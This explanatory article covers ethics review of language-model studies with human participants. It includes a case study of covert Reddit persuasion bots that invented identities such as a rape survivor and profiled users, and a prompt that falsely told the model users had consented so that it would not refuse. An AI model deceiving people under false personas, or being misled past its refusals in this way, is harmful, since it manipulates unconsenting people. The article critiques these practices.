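# Ethics review of studies that use language models with human participants or as simulated participants

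## What review boards oversee, and when a language model study falls under their rules

Ethics review is a research institution's check on a study of people before the study starts. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) does the review. Most other countries have research ethics committees that do much the same job. Boards now receive proposals for studies that use language models, which are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. Some researchers have volunteers talk to a chatbot, a language model set up for conversation, and measure whether it changes their minds. Others use no volunteers and instead prompt a model to fill in a questionnaire as, for example, a retired teacher from Ohio might. Boards have to decide which of these studies they oversee and on what terms, using rules written before these chatbots existed.

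Review boards at most American universities follow the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects (45 CFR 46, subpart A). The current version took effect in July 2018, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces it in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It can also send someone to observe researchers obtaining consent, and halt a study that violates the board's requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overturn a rejection.

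The rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. A university study with no federal money may fall outside the rule, but many universities have their own policies that apply the same standards to all their research on people. A company that tests persuasion on its own users at its own expense usually does not have to follow the rule.

HHS publishes flowcharts that put a board's questions in order: whether an activity is research with human subjects, whether it is exempt, and whether the board can waive consent. The board also considers the level of risk during these steps. All of these steps can be applied to an online study in which university researchers pay 500 adults to take part. The researchers tell participants that they will discuss a policy, such as a rise in local bus fares, with a chatbot. They measure participants' opinions of the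 policy before and after the conversation.

### Is it research, and is there a human subject?

The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." It explicitly excludes journalism, oral history and public health surveillance. The bus fare study counts as research because the researchers want to learn how chatbots persuade people in general. If the university's transport office ran the same conversations only to find out whether its own help bot annoyed customers, with no plan to apply the answer elsewhere, that would probably not be research, and the board would not need to consider it further.

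*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, applies the same distinction to AI tools. Testing an algorithm for use only on the dataset it came from can fall outside the definition of research, but building a tool for a broader community, or for data that nobody has collected yet, is research.

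The definition of a human subject matters more for language model studies. A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does at least one of two things: (1) "obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses or studies them, or (2) "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information."

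The 500 adults are human subjects because giving them a chatbot to see what happens is an intervention, which includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. The chats may also be interactions, which include communication between investigator and subject. One could object that a chatbot is not an investigator, but the adults would still be human subjects because of the intervention.

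Under the identifiable-information part of the definition, information must be both private and identifiable. Information is private if it concerns behavior that a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, like a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. The rule does not cover private information that is not identifiable (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A researcher who only reads posts on an open forum may therefore have no human subjects. If the researcher replies to the posts to see how the people who wrote them react, those people are human subjects.

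SACHRP argued that removing names from a dataset no longer guarantees that the people in it can't be identified, since anyone with a second dataset may be able to put the names back. The rule requires federal agencies to reexamine the term "identifiable" at least every four years, and in 2022 the committee called that reexamination overdue.

The words "about whom" are also hard to apply. For example, if researchers scrape photographs only to teach a system what faces look like, it is unclear whether the photographs count as information about the people in them. In a version of its paper that HHS posted in July 2022, the committee answered that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research should count as human subjects. By October it had expanded this answer to say that the drafters of the regulation never meant boards to inquire separately into what information is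 "about," and that doing so would burden boards needlessly.

A language model can play three roles in a study, and the definition of a human subject treats them differently. It can talk to participants, as in the bus fare study, and this intervention makes them human subjects. It can process their data, for instance by transcribing interviews or sorting free-text answers. That doesn't change who is a human subject, but it raises a confidentiality question about where the transcripts go, as any outside software service would. The model can also stand in for participants and answer the questionnaire itself. The disputes over ethics review mostly concern the first and third roles.

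If the researchers replaced their 500 adults with 500 prompts, they would no longer be interacting with human participants. The study could then fall under the rule only if they used or generated identifiable private information about a real person, as they might with a digital twin, a simulated participant built from one person's interviews or records. SACHRP raised a similar issue when it asked whether AI would let researchers create "virtual subjects" and study them free of regulation, yet "without meaningful difference from research on identifiable data." It referred the question to the HHS Secretary without answering it.

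### Is the study exempt?

Exempt research involves human subjects but falls in a listed low-risk category, so most of the rule's requirements don't apply to it. The word "exempt" misleads people. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences reminds its researchers in *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories* that an exempt study still gets some board oversight.

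One exemption covers research that consists only of tests, surveys, interviews or the observation of public behavior. The bus fare study's questionnaires would qualify on their own, but the conversation between the two questionnaires is an intervention, so the study falls under a different exemption, the one for "benign behavioral interventions" at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3).

This exemption covers only adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the collection of information. Researchers may collect data only through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording, so they cannot use heart monitors or saliva samples. The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions: the records do not readily identify anyone; disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation; or the board carries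 out a limited review of the privacy safeguards. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

Under SACHRP guidance published by HHS (2017), a brief intervention lasts from a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day, although data collection can continue for longer. This is advice, not law, but boards can use it as a guide. In one of its worked examples, nursing home staff play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee saw nothing harmful in the music but still denied the exemption because two weeks is not brief. On the same reading, a ten-minute chat about bus fares qualifies, but a month of nightly conversations with a companion chatbot is too long, even if the conversations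 are pleasant.

Deception has its own condition. If researchers deceive people about the nature or purposes of the study, the exemption is unavailable unless those people agreed to take part after learning that they would be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research." They need not know what the researchers are hiding. They do need to know that something is hidden. Three more examples from the HHS guidance mark out the territory:

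- Restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey and hear that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The researchers then randomly vary whether customers see a suggested service charge. This is exempt.
- Students use a simulated dating app on which a member of the study team, posing as a date, rejects every one of them. They too know in advance that the researchers are withholding something, but many will feel humiliated. This is not exempt.
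- Researchers film pedestrians while altering the timing of a walk signal. The pedestrians have agreed to nothing, so this is not exempt either, harmless as it looks.

Some universities are stricter than the federal regulation. UNC Charlotte (2023) adds the requirements that the hidden fact be unlikely to significantly affect people's willingness to take part, and that researchers not mislead them about anything that could seriously upset them. A study that warns participants they may be deceived, but doesn't tell them they are talking to a chatbot, could therefore be exempt at another university but need fuller review at Charlotte if enough people would have declined to talk to a machine.

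The bus fare study probably qualifies for the exemption, but its consent form and transcripts could cause problems. The form may mention a discussion with a chatbot but omit that the chatbot will argue for one side. That would hide the study's purpose, so the researchers would need to give the advance warning even though participants know they are talking to a machine. The transcripts may also identify participants, even if the survey file contains no names, because people type their employers, street names and diagnoses into chat boxes. The researchers would then have to show that disclosure would do no harm, or ask for the limited review.

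The third detail is the hardest to settle. Researchers who study persuasion usually want a lasting effect. It is hard to call a lasting change of mind about bus fares adverse, but easy to call a lasting false belief about a vaccine adverse. Whether the intervention is benign therefore depends on what the researchers instruct the chatbot to argue and whether its facts are right, and the regulation has no test for either.

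The exemption may also change. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS wrote that it was considering revising the Common Rule, for example by widening exemptions for certain low-risk research. A summary of the 2026 federal agenda by APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter piece hostile to the plan, reported on September 20 that HHS was still working on the proposal and had not published it. The 2018 text applies until a final rule replaces it.

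### Is the risk minimal, and can the board waive consent?

A study that qualifies for no exemption goes to the board, and the type of review depends largely on whether its risk is minimal. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no worse than what people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. If a minimal-risk study also falls in a category on a federal list, the chair or one experienced reviewer can approve it without a meeting, but only the full board can refuse it. A study above minimal risk needs approval by majority vote at a convened meeting.

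Talking with a chatbot about bus fares for ten minutes is clearly minimal risk, but recruiting people in a mental health crisis to discuss suicide with it would not be. For cases in between, the answer depends on a comparison with daily life, which changes over time. SACHRP expected most research on existing data to count as minimal risk because data collection has become "a ubiquitous reality of everyday life." By the same logic, as more people argue with chatbots at home, it becomes easier to call such an argument minimal risk in a study. That is a slightly uncomfortable way to set a standard, since the harm may have become more common without becoming any smaller.

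Boards weigh risks to subjects against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained. Under the rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks. A board can therefore consider whether the chatbot will distress any of the 500 participants, but should not consider whether a political campaign will later use the findings on five million other people. SACHRP thought most boards would read this provision as excluding group harm, meaning harm to a community or category of people, including those who took no part in the study. The committee objected to counting benefits to society while excluding harms to it.

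Consent is the default for research that is not exempt. Researchers must give people the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" before deciding, including the purposes of the research, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and the right to quit without penalty. In the bus fare study this costs the researchers very little. Where it would cost a lot, a board may waive consent or alter it under 46.116(f), provided it finds and documents all of the following:

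1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the work with that information in a non-identifiable form.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive additional pertinent information afterwards, which usually means a debriefing about what the researchers hid and why.

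This list does not include participants' advance agreement. A board can therefore approve a covert field experiment, which studies people in their ordinary surroundings without their knowledge, even though it could never qualify as a benign behavioral intervention. University of Zurich researchers ran a study of this kind on Reddit users, under Swiss rules.

A waiver and an alteration have these same five conditions, but a waiver can remove more. With an alteration, the board can omit specific items from the consent form, such as the purpose of the study, but not the general requirements, which include the reasonable-person standard. Read literally, this means that if a board thinks reasonable people would want to know they are talking to a machine, it cannot use an alteration to withhold that information. It would have to waive the consent requirement itself.

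Suppose the bus fare researchers tell their 500 adults that they will be talking to another participant, who is really the chatbot. If the consent form includes a general warning about deception, the study might still be exempt. Without the warning, it needs a waiver or an alteration of consent. If the researchers also drop the form and send the chatbot into a public forum to argue with whoever is there, an alteration is not enough and the study needs a waiver. The board's decision then depends mostly on the second and fourth conditions, and the regulation does not define "practicably" or "adversely affect."

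## May researchers hide a persuasive chatbot from the people it talks to?

Review boards can try out those two conditions on one well-documented case. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran language model accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds publicly award the commenter a "delta." The forum bans undisclosed AI content, but the researchers did not tell the members or the volunteer moderators what they were doing.

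### What the bots did

The researchers, who have not made their names public, described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* They assigned posts at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models used these inferences to write the reply. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers trained a model on older comments that had won deltas. In every condition, the software drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best one, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The researchers wrote that a team member checked each comment for harmful or unethical content.

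Those checks let through a lot of made-up personal details. In the post *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the subreddit's moderators listed bots that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to code the comments that the moderators later released, and found that 42.9% claimed some personal identity. All of these claims were false, though many may have been as mild as working in tech.

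The researchers also lied to the model in the prompt for guessing users' traits. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt said the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented, and the researchers presumably added the line so that the model would not refuse to profile people.

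Published counts of the comments differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,532 comments in the released archive. The archive is probably incomplete, because it covers 33 accounts and the researchers said they had launched 34. Some comments may also have disappeared before anyone saved them. The draft paper gives a lower figure of 1,061 posts, presumably because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running.

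The researchers mainly reported that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. Posters gave deltas to 18% of the personalized comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the community-aligned ones, against about 3% of comments by humans. This comparison is weak because the researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which cut their sample from 1,061 to 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, this removed a disproportionate number of failures. Of all the comments The Decoder counted, fewer than 8% won a delta.

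The human baseline is also a problem because nobody assigned people to posts at random. It includes direct replies of any quality from anyone who chose to comment, while the bots answered only posts that had passed a filter and submitted the best of 16 drafts. Some of the comments counted as human may also have come from other people's chatbots.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison among the bots, at least before the deletions. The results were 18% with personalization and 17% without it, each with a margin of error of five points or more. The profiling, which was the most intrusive part of the experiment, therefore produced no measurable gain.

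### A committee that could only advise

The plan reached the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The application covered four studies, and only this one used AI bots. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging." The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

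The researchers then informed nobody and broke the rules. They were free to do so because the committee's opinions are not legally binding. An American board could have made the same advice binding.

The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. The committee evidently processed the application and let the study go ahead, but it had advised following the platform's rules, so it is hard to conclude that it approved a plan to break them. The plan also changed after the review. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had considered "values based arguments," and the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

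The university also told Swissinfo that the researchers are responsible, because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards. If that is right, the team was relying on a review by an institution that no longer supervised it, and it is unclear whether any other institution did.

The researchers revealed the experiment to the moderators in March 2025 and proposed to debrief the subreddit. The moderators instead filed a complaint and asked the university to oppose publication. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The university declined to oppose publication. On April 26 the moderators told their members about the experiment. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands,"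 and within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologized. One of them wrote to a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

The university also promised a detailed investigation, including of its own review process. It does not appear to have published the outcome, and Reddit does not appear to have said what became of its demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that the profiling might have violated data protection law. At the time, she had not opened a formal inquiry and did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals involved.

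The paper's withdrawal left open what should happen to the comments. The moderators released them because members had "a right to know," and Jaidka and Ahmed argue that ignoring such episodes does nothing to reduce the risk. They describe their analysis as exempt from board review because it covers public posts by machines and no personally identifiable information about humans. (Under the Common Rule, it would need no exemption because it has no human subjects.) Their position is reasonable for the text of the comments, but it would not extend to the users' replies or the profiles of those users.

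The moderators opposed publication mainly because they wanted researchers to have "a disincentive to violating communities in this way." Reuse by outsiders does little to weaken that disincentive, because the original team gets no paper from it.

### Was the secrecy justified?

The researchers argued that the topic's "high societal importance" made the study crucial even if it meant disobeying the subreddit's rules. Their best argument, in comments quoted in Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, was that experiments with consent "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts," as people would be when they met a real propagandist's bots. They added that their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a subreddit that averages 7,000. The university similarly told the moderators that the findings were important and that there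 was little risk of trauma or other harm.

The moderators thought no finding could justify the method, writing that "even a properly designed study conducted in this way would be unethical." Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

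Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, told Swissinfo that the issue was not only deception but also "willfully breaking the rules of a community of human beings" who build trust on those rules. This objection is narrower and more useful than a general dislike of deception, because it explains why the same comments might have been less objectionable on a forum that allowed bots.

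Critics often compared the case with Facebook's emotional contagion study, which caused an outcry in 2014. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered users' news feeds to test whether seeing more positive or more negative posts would change what they wrote, and found a slight effect. Facebook defended the research as important but later admitted that it had done it the wrong way. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Zurich case "felt a lot more personal" (*‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’*, 2025). Facebook had rearranged real posts from users' friends, whereas the Zurich bots argued with individuals under invented identities.

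The Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies have used scandals like the Facebook affair as a reason to restrict public-interest research while continuing to experiment on their own users.

Other scholars accept deception under certain conditions. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, psychologists who study misinformation, wrote in 2023 that in some experiments "it would be impossible to study how participants naturally respond" without deception. But they want researchers to tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research, though the description of the topic can be vague, and to get explicit consent to use their data.

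In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) are more permissive of covert research. They define social challenge studies as research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception, much as medical researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They say researchers who use full deception should justify it to an oversight board, show that no less harmful method exists, keep exposure small and debrief people where possible. Researchers should also "get approval from the community if you cannot get individual consent," for example from a platform or its moderators.

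A moderator may not be able to consent on behalf of four million people, and Sen and colleagues themselves write that consultation should not replace individual consent. Still, asking the moderators would have done some good. They knew why members came, and they could have objected to the fake trauma survivors before anyone encountered one. They also had a record of agreeing to help researchers. One told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers," especially those who ask first.

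### Could an American board have waived consent?

The Common Rule did not govern the Zurich study, but its five conditions for a waiver help to show where the study went wrong.

The risk to most users was probably minimal, because arguing with a stranger who may be lying is an ordinary part of Reddit and these users had asked for counterarguments. But the exceptions are serious. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that in a thread about sexual violence against men, a bot claiming to be a survivor of statutory rape wrote that it was "not the same experience as a violent/traumatic rape." A real survivor could easily have been reading. The Decoder found a bot that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, although the researchers had said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. A board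 would have to judge the study by the comments its safeguards let through, and on that basis it should not have found the risk minimal.

Whether the researchers could "practicably" have done the work without a waiver depends on how they framed the question. Asking for individual consent would have spoiled a study of how people on a live forum react to bots they don't suspect, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers to test whether a language model persuades better than a person. A board that accepts the narrowest framing will find almost any covert study impracticable with consent, so it should ask how much the covert version would add to a study with volunteers. The moderators said they would have refused permission, but that does not make asking for it impracticable.

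The condition on identifiable private information would probably not have stopped the study, because the posts were public and mostly pseudonymous, and a bot can't tailor a reply to a person without using that person's history. Data protection law may be stricter than the Common Rule here, since guessing someone's ethnicity and politics can be a problem even when the posts are public.

The study fails most clearly on rights and welfare. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) argues that dealing with an AI system should be each person's own choice, in everyday life as well as in a study. Members of r/changemyview had in effect made that choice by joining a forum that banned undisclosed bots, and the researchers overrode it. The argument would be weaker on a forum with no such rule.

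The researchers handled debriefing better than the rest, at least in intention. They planned a disclosure and shared their draft and account names with the moderators. But a public announcement reaches only people who happen to see it, and posters cannot learn from it what the profiling model had inferred about them.

An American board following these conditions should therefore have refused the waiver, mainly because of the invented identities and the broken forum rule. The decision would have been much less clear if the study had used no fake biographies and had the moderators' permission.

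### What researchers can learn with consent

Two large sets of experiments show how much of the Zurich question researchers can answer with volunteers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants gave informed consent, and an Oxford departmental ethics committee, a board at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT's committee on human subjects cleared the research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

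The average persuasive setup moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9 points. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average. This is consistent with the Reddit experiment, where the personalized and generic bots performed almost equally well, but the researchers found it without secretly profiling anyone. When they followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The Zurich team reported no follow-up, and a delta shows only that a poster was impressed at the time.

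These participants had come to talk to a chatbot for a survey, so the experiments do not fully answer the objection that people behave differently when they are unaware. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering it. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 paid participants talked with either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Everyone gave informed consent, and both the Oxford committee and the AI Security Institute's board approved the research.

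The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points relative to a neutral chat, while elite debaters shifted them by 8.3 and randomly chosen laypeople by 4.7. Participants were assigned to their partners at random, unlike in the Reddit baseline, so this is much better evidence that AI out-persuades people. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and human fundraisers raised it by about 7. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

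Researchers can therefore hide the chatbot while telling people that they are in a study. The 2026 participants knew that they were in an experiment but not whether they were talking to a machine, and Murphy and Greene would allow roughly this. Researchers could test invented biographies in the same way, provided that they left out the most distressing ones and debriefed people afterwards.

Participants who consent to an experiment still know they are being studied. Those in both sets of experiments had signed up and were being paid, and people who would never volunteer may respond differently. The 2026 conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A consented experiment also can't show how bots affect a community's trust over several months, or whether anyone detects them. The Zurich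 team did learn something about detection. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within two weeks, and the researchers reported that users never complained that AI was behind the remaining accounts.

The covert experiment was less realistic than its defenders suggested because people on r/changemyview, unlike most of a propagandist's targets, have asked strangers to change their minds. The researchers took on all the ethical problems of working in secret, and their sample was still unusual.

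Researchers could study some of the remaining questions on a forum that agrees to host the work. Where individual consent is impractical, Sen and colleagues suggest clear public notice and an easy way to opt out. Moderators could, for instance, announce that some accounts will be bots over the next six months without saying which ones. The notice would make members wary, so the results would probably understate how well a hidden bot can persuade people who suspect nothing.

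## Is ordinary ethics review enough for chatbot studies?

Telling participants about the chatbot helps, but the board still can't review in advance everything the chatbot will say. The board can read every question in a questionnaire before anyone answers it, but for a chatbot it can read only the instructions to the model and perhaps some sample conversations, because the model will write something different for each participant.

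The chatbot may also change during the study. UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* lists retraining, vendor updates, new model versions and edited prompts among the possible causes. Researchers control only some of these. Unless they run the model on their own machines, every message also goes to an outside company, which may store it, let its staff read it or use it to train other models.

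Interviewers improvise too, and ethics boards handle this by approving a topic guide and relying on the interviewer's training. But an interviewer who sees a participant start to cry can stop, while a chatbot may carry on, and it may be the next day before anyone reads the conversation.

### More disclosure under the existing rules

Several universities now ask researchers for more information but apply the same federal rules. In *New Form* (2025), Northeastern University announced a pilot form for studies that use AI and wrote that it "does not change any expectations related to review." Researchers use the form to explain how they will tell participants about the AI and to describe risks such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The University of Michigan added questions about AI to its application in May 2026 and explains the change in *AI Use in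 Human Research Studies*.

The case for relying on ordinary review is that the Common Rule is already general enough to cover chatbot studies. It requires boards to check that researchers minimize risks, protect confidentiality and, where appropriate, monitor the data to keep participants safe. A board that knows how chatbots work can apply all of these requirements to studies that use them.

The universities agree that researchers should normally tell participants about the AI, but they differ on exceptions. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI) in Human Subjects*, updated in May 2025, requires that participants know when, how and where they will interact with generative AI. If that knowledge would spoil the data, researchers must follow the university's separate guidance on deception. They may conceal that an AI is manipulating a participant's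 surroundings only in minimal-risk research. The University of Michigan accepts "a justification when disclosure is not appropriate." San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* advises researchers to "always disclose and get consent of AI usage" and states no exceptions.

In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Michigan could approve that design if the researchers gave a good reason. NC State would treat it as incomplete disclosure. San Diego State might accept a consent form saying that some partners would be AI, but a form that never mentioned AI would go against its advice.

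NC State also bars AI from obtaining consent by itself. A trained human investigator must be present unless the study is exempt or has a waiver of consent. The rule is especially sensible for persuasion studies, since a model that can change people's minds might also be good at getting them to sign up.

The universities differ most in the details of their guidance on monitoring. San Diego State wants a monitoring plan for every study involving AI. NC State decides according to risk whether investigators must directly monitor an AI intervention, and for health studies it wants an established treatment or standard of care to run alongside the AI. Michigan asks how researchers will watch for model drift, a change in performance over time, and requires approval before they change how they use AI. The approval requirement doesn't help much if a vendor updates the model without warning. UMass Lowell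 suggests fixing the model version where possible and pausing enrollment after a material change.

UMass Lowell also gives the most specific guidance on distress. It asks researchers to state how the system will handle self-harm, abuse and emergencies, whether a qualified person will review risky outputs and how quickly, and when the study will stop. One of its examples is a chatbot that gives healthy students tips on sleep and stress. Even there, the board should examine what happens if a student discloses a crisis. For the bus fare study, a visible exit button, a contact for help and regular checks of the transcripts would probably be enough.

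More disclosure does less to address the risks of sharing data with an outside company. NC State does not let researchers give generative AI tools identifiable data that could put participants at risk, such as recordings about illegal topics. In an open chat, though, participants decide what to type, and a warning on the consent form won't stop all of them from sharing such information. UMass Lowell more modestly advises researchers not to promise that data will be deleted or kept out of training if they cannot verify that the vendor will comply.

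### What the Therabot trial needed

A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how much supervision a risky chatbot study can require. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reported on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them received Therabot and 104 were controls. For almost three quarters of the Therabot group, the chatbot was their only treatment.

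The team prompted participants daily for four weeks and then left Therabot available for another four. If the chatbot detected suicidal thoughts or other high-risk content, it offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line. Researchers also reviewed conversations and were ready to intervene.

Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate responses such as giving medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so these 28 cases arose among more than 25,000 messages. A board that had read a hundred sample exchanges beforehand would probably have seen neither kind of problem. For a study like this, who reads the conversations, and how soon, matters more than whether the samples look good.

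In the Therabot trial, average symptoms fell by 51% for participants with depression and 31% for those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. All three groups improved significantly more than the controls. Dartmouth compared the results to those of outpatient therapy. But the controls were on a waiting list, so the trial can't show how Therabot compares with a therapist or how much of the improvement came from regular attention. Heinz and colleagues called for a study with an active control condition.

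The trial is good evidence that researchers can run a high-risk chatbot study without new regulations, but weaker evidence that ordinary review will make every team do it this well. Therabot's team had advantages that a graduate student who rents a commercial model does not have. The developers had worked on Therabot with psychologists and psychiatrists since 2019, and before the trial they found that more than 90% of an earlier version's responses followed good therapeutic practice. They also host the model on university servers. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Valley News (2026) that only approved researchers see the conversations and that the team has never trained on them.

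Heinz also said that some users had become attached to the chatbot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended. The team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. None of the university guidance above deals directly with this risk, although NC State's mentions dependence on technology. A board could easily miss it, since losing access to a chatbot doesn't look like an injury. As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only inside approved studies.

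### Similar studies, different rulings

For low-risk work, the problem with ordinary review is inconsistency. Four research teams in 2026 collected people's responses to help them evaluate language models, and the four studies ended up with four different ethical statuses:

- For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), participants scored a model's answers to fictional requests for advice. A departmental committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the study.
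- For *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers' board deemed the study exempt from ongoing oversight.
- For *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), participants judged whether research briefs satisfied certain constraints. The author's institution does not require formal review of low-risk rating studies.
- Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 physicians to choose between two treatments or other actions in each of 50 difficult cases, and compared their choices with those of 12 models. Harvard Medical School's board ruled that this was not human subjects research.

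The Harvard ruling is hard to reconcile with what the researchers did. They surveyed living physicians and estimated how much weight each one gave to values such as patient autonomy. The board may have seen the physicians as experts supplying a benchmark. Still, the physicians probably lost little protection as a result of the ruling, because an anonymous survey of adults would almost certainly have been exempt anyway.

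The labels also make it harder for readers to tell what review took place. Authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, fill in a checklist that asks whether their paper describes the risks to participants and whether they obtained review board approval or an equivalent. *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* and *Models Recall What They Violate* all answer "Yes", although one of the studies had no formal review.

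AI researchers used to say even less about ethics review. McKee used a language model to check conference papers that collected data from people. By this count, 53.6% of those at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 reported independent ethical review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI, another large AI conference, from 2021 to 2023. The weighted average was 25.8%. These figures measure reporting rather than review, since some researchers may have obtained approval without mentioning it, and they are now several years old.

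### Harm to people outside the study

Some critics think the Common Rule itself leaves out important harms, so better forms and more consistent rulings would not satisfy them. SACHRP argued in 2022 that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. Part of its complaint was that exemptions written before modern AI often let researchers use data that people had shared for other reasons, such as medical records and social media posts. This problem matters less for chatbot studies, where participants usually know about the research and agree to it.

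The committee's argument about group harm applies more directly. Suppose the bus fare researchers find that recent immigrants change their minds more readily than other participants, and they publish the prompts that worked best on them. The ten-minute chats were harmless to the immigrants in the study, but a campaign may use the same prompts on other immigrants in the next election. The board may count the new knowledge as a benefit, but not this use of it as a risk. SACHRP pointed out the same imbalance in consent forms, where researchers must describe expected benefits to other people but only the risks to participants.

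Boards can reply that judging a study's possible political consequences isn't their job. A committee that includes a chemist, a nurse and a local pastor has no special ability to forecast election campaigns. If boards could reject studies on those grounds, some would also reject studies whose conclusions they disliked.

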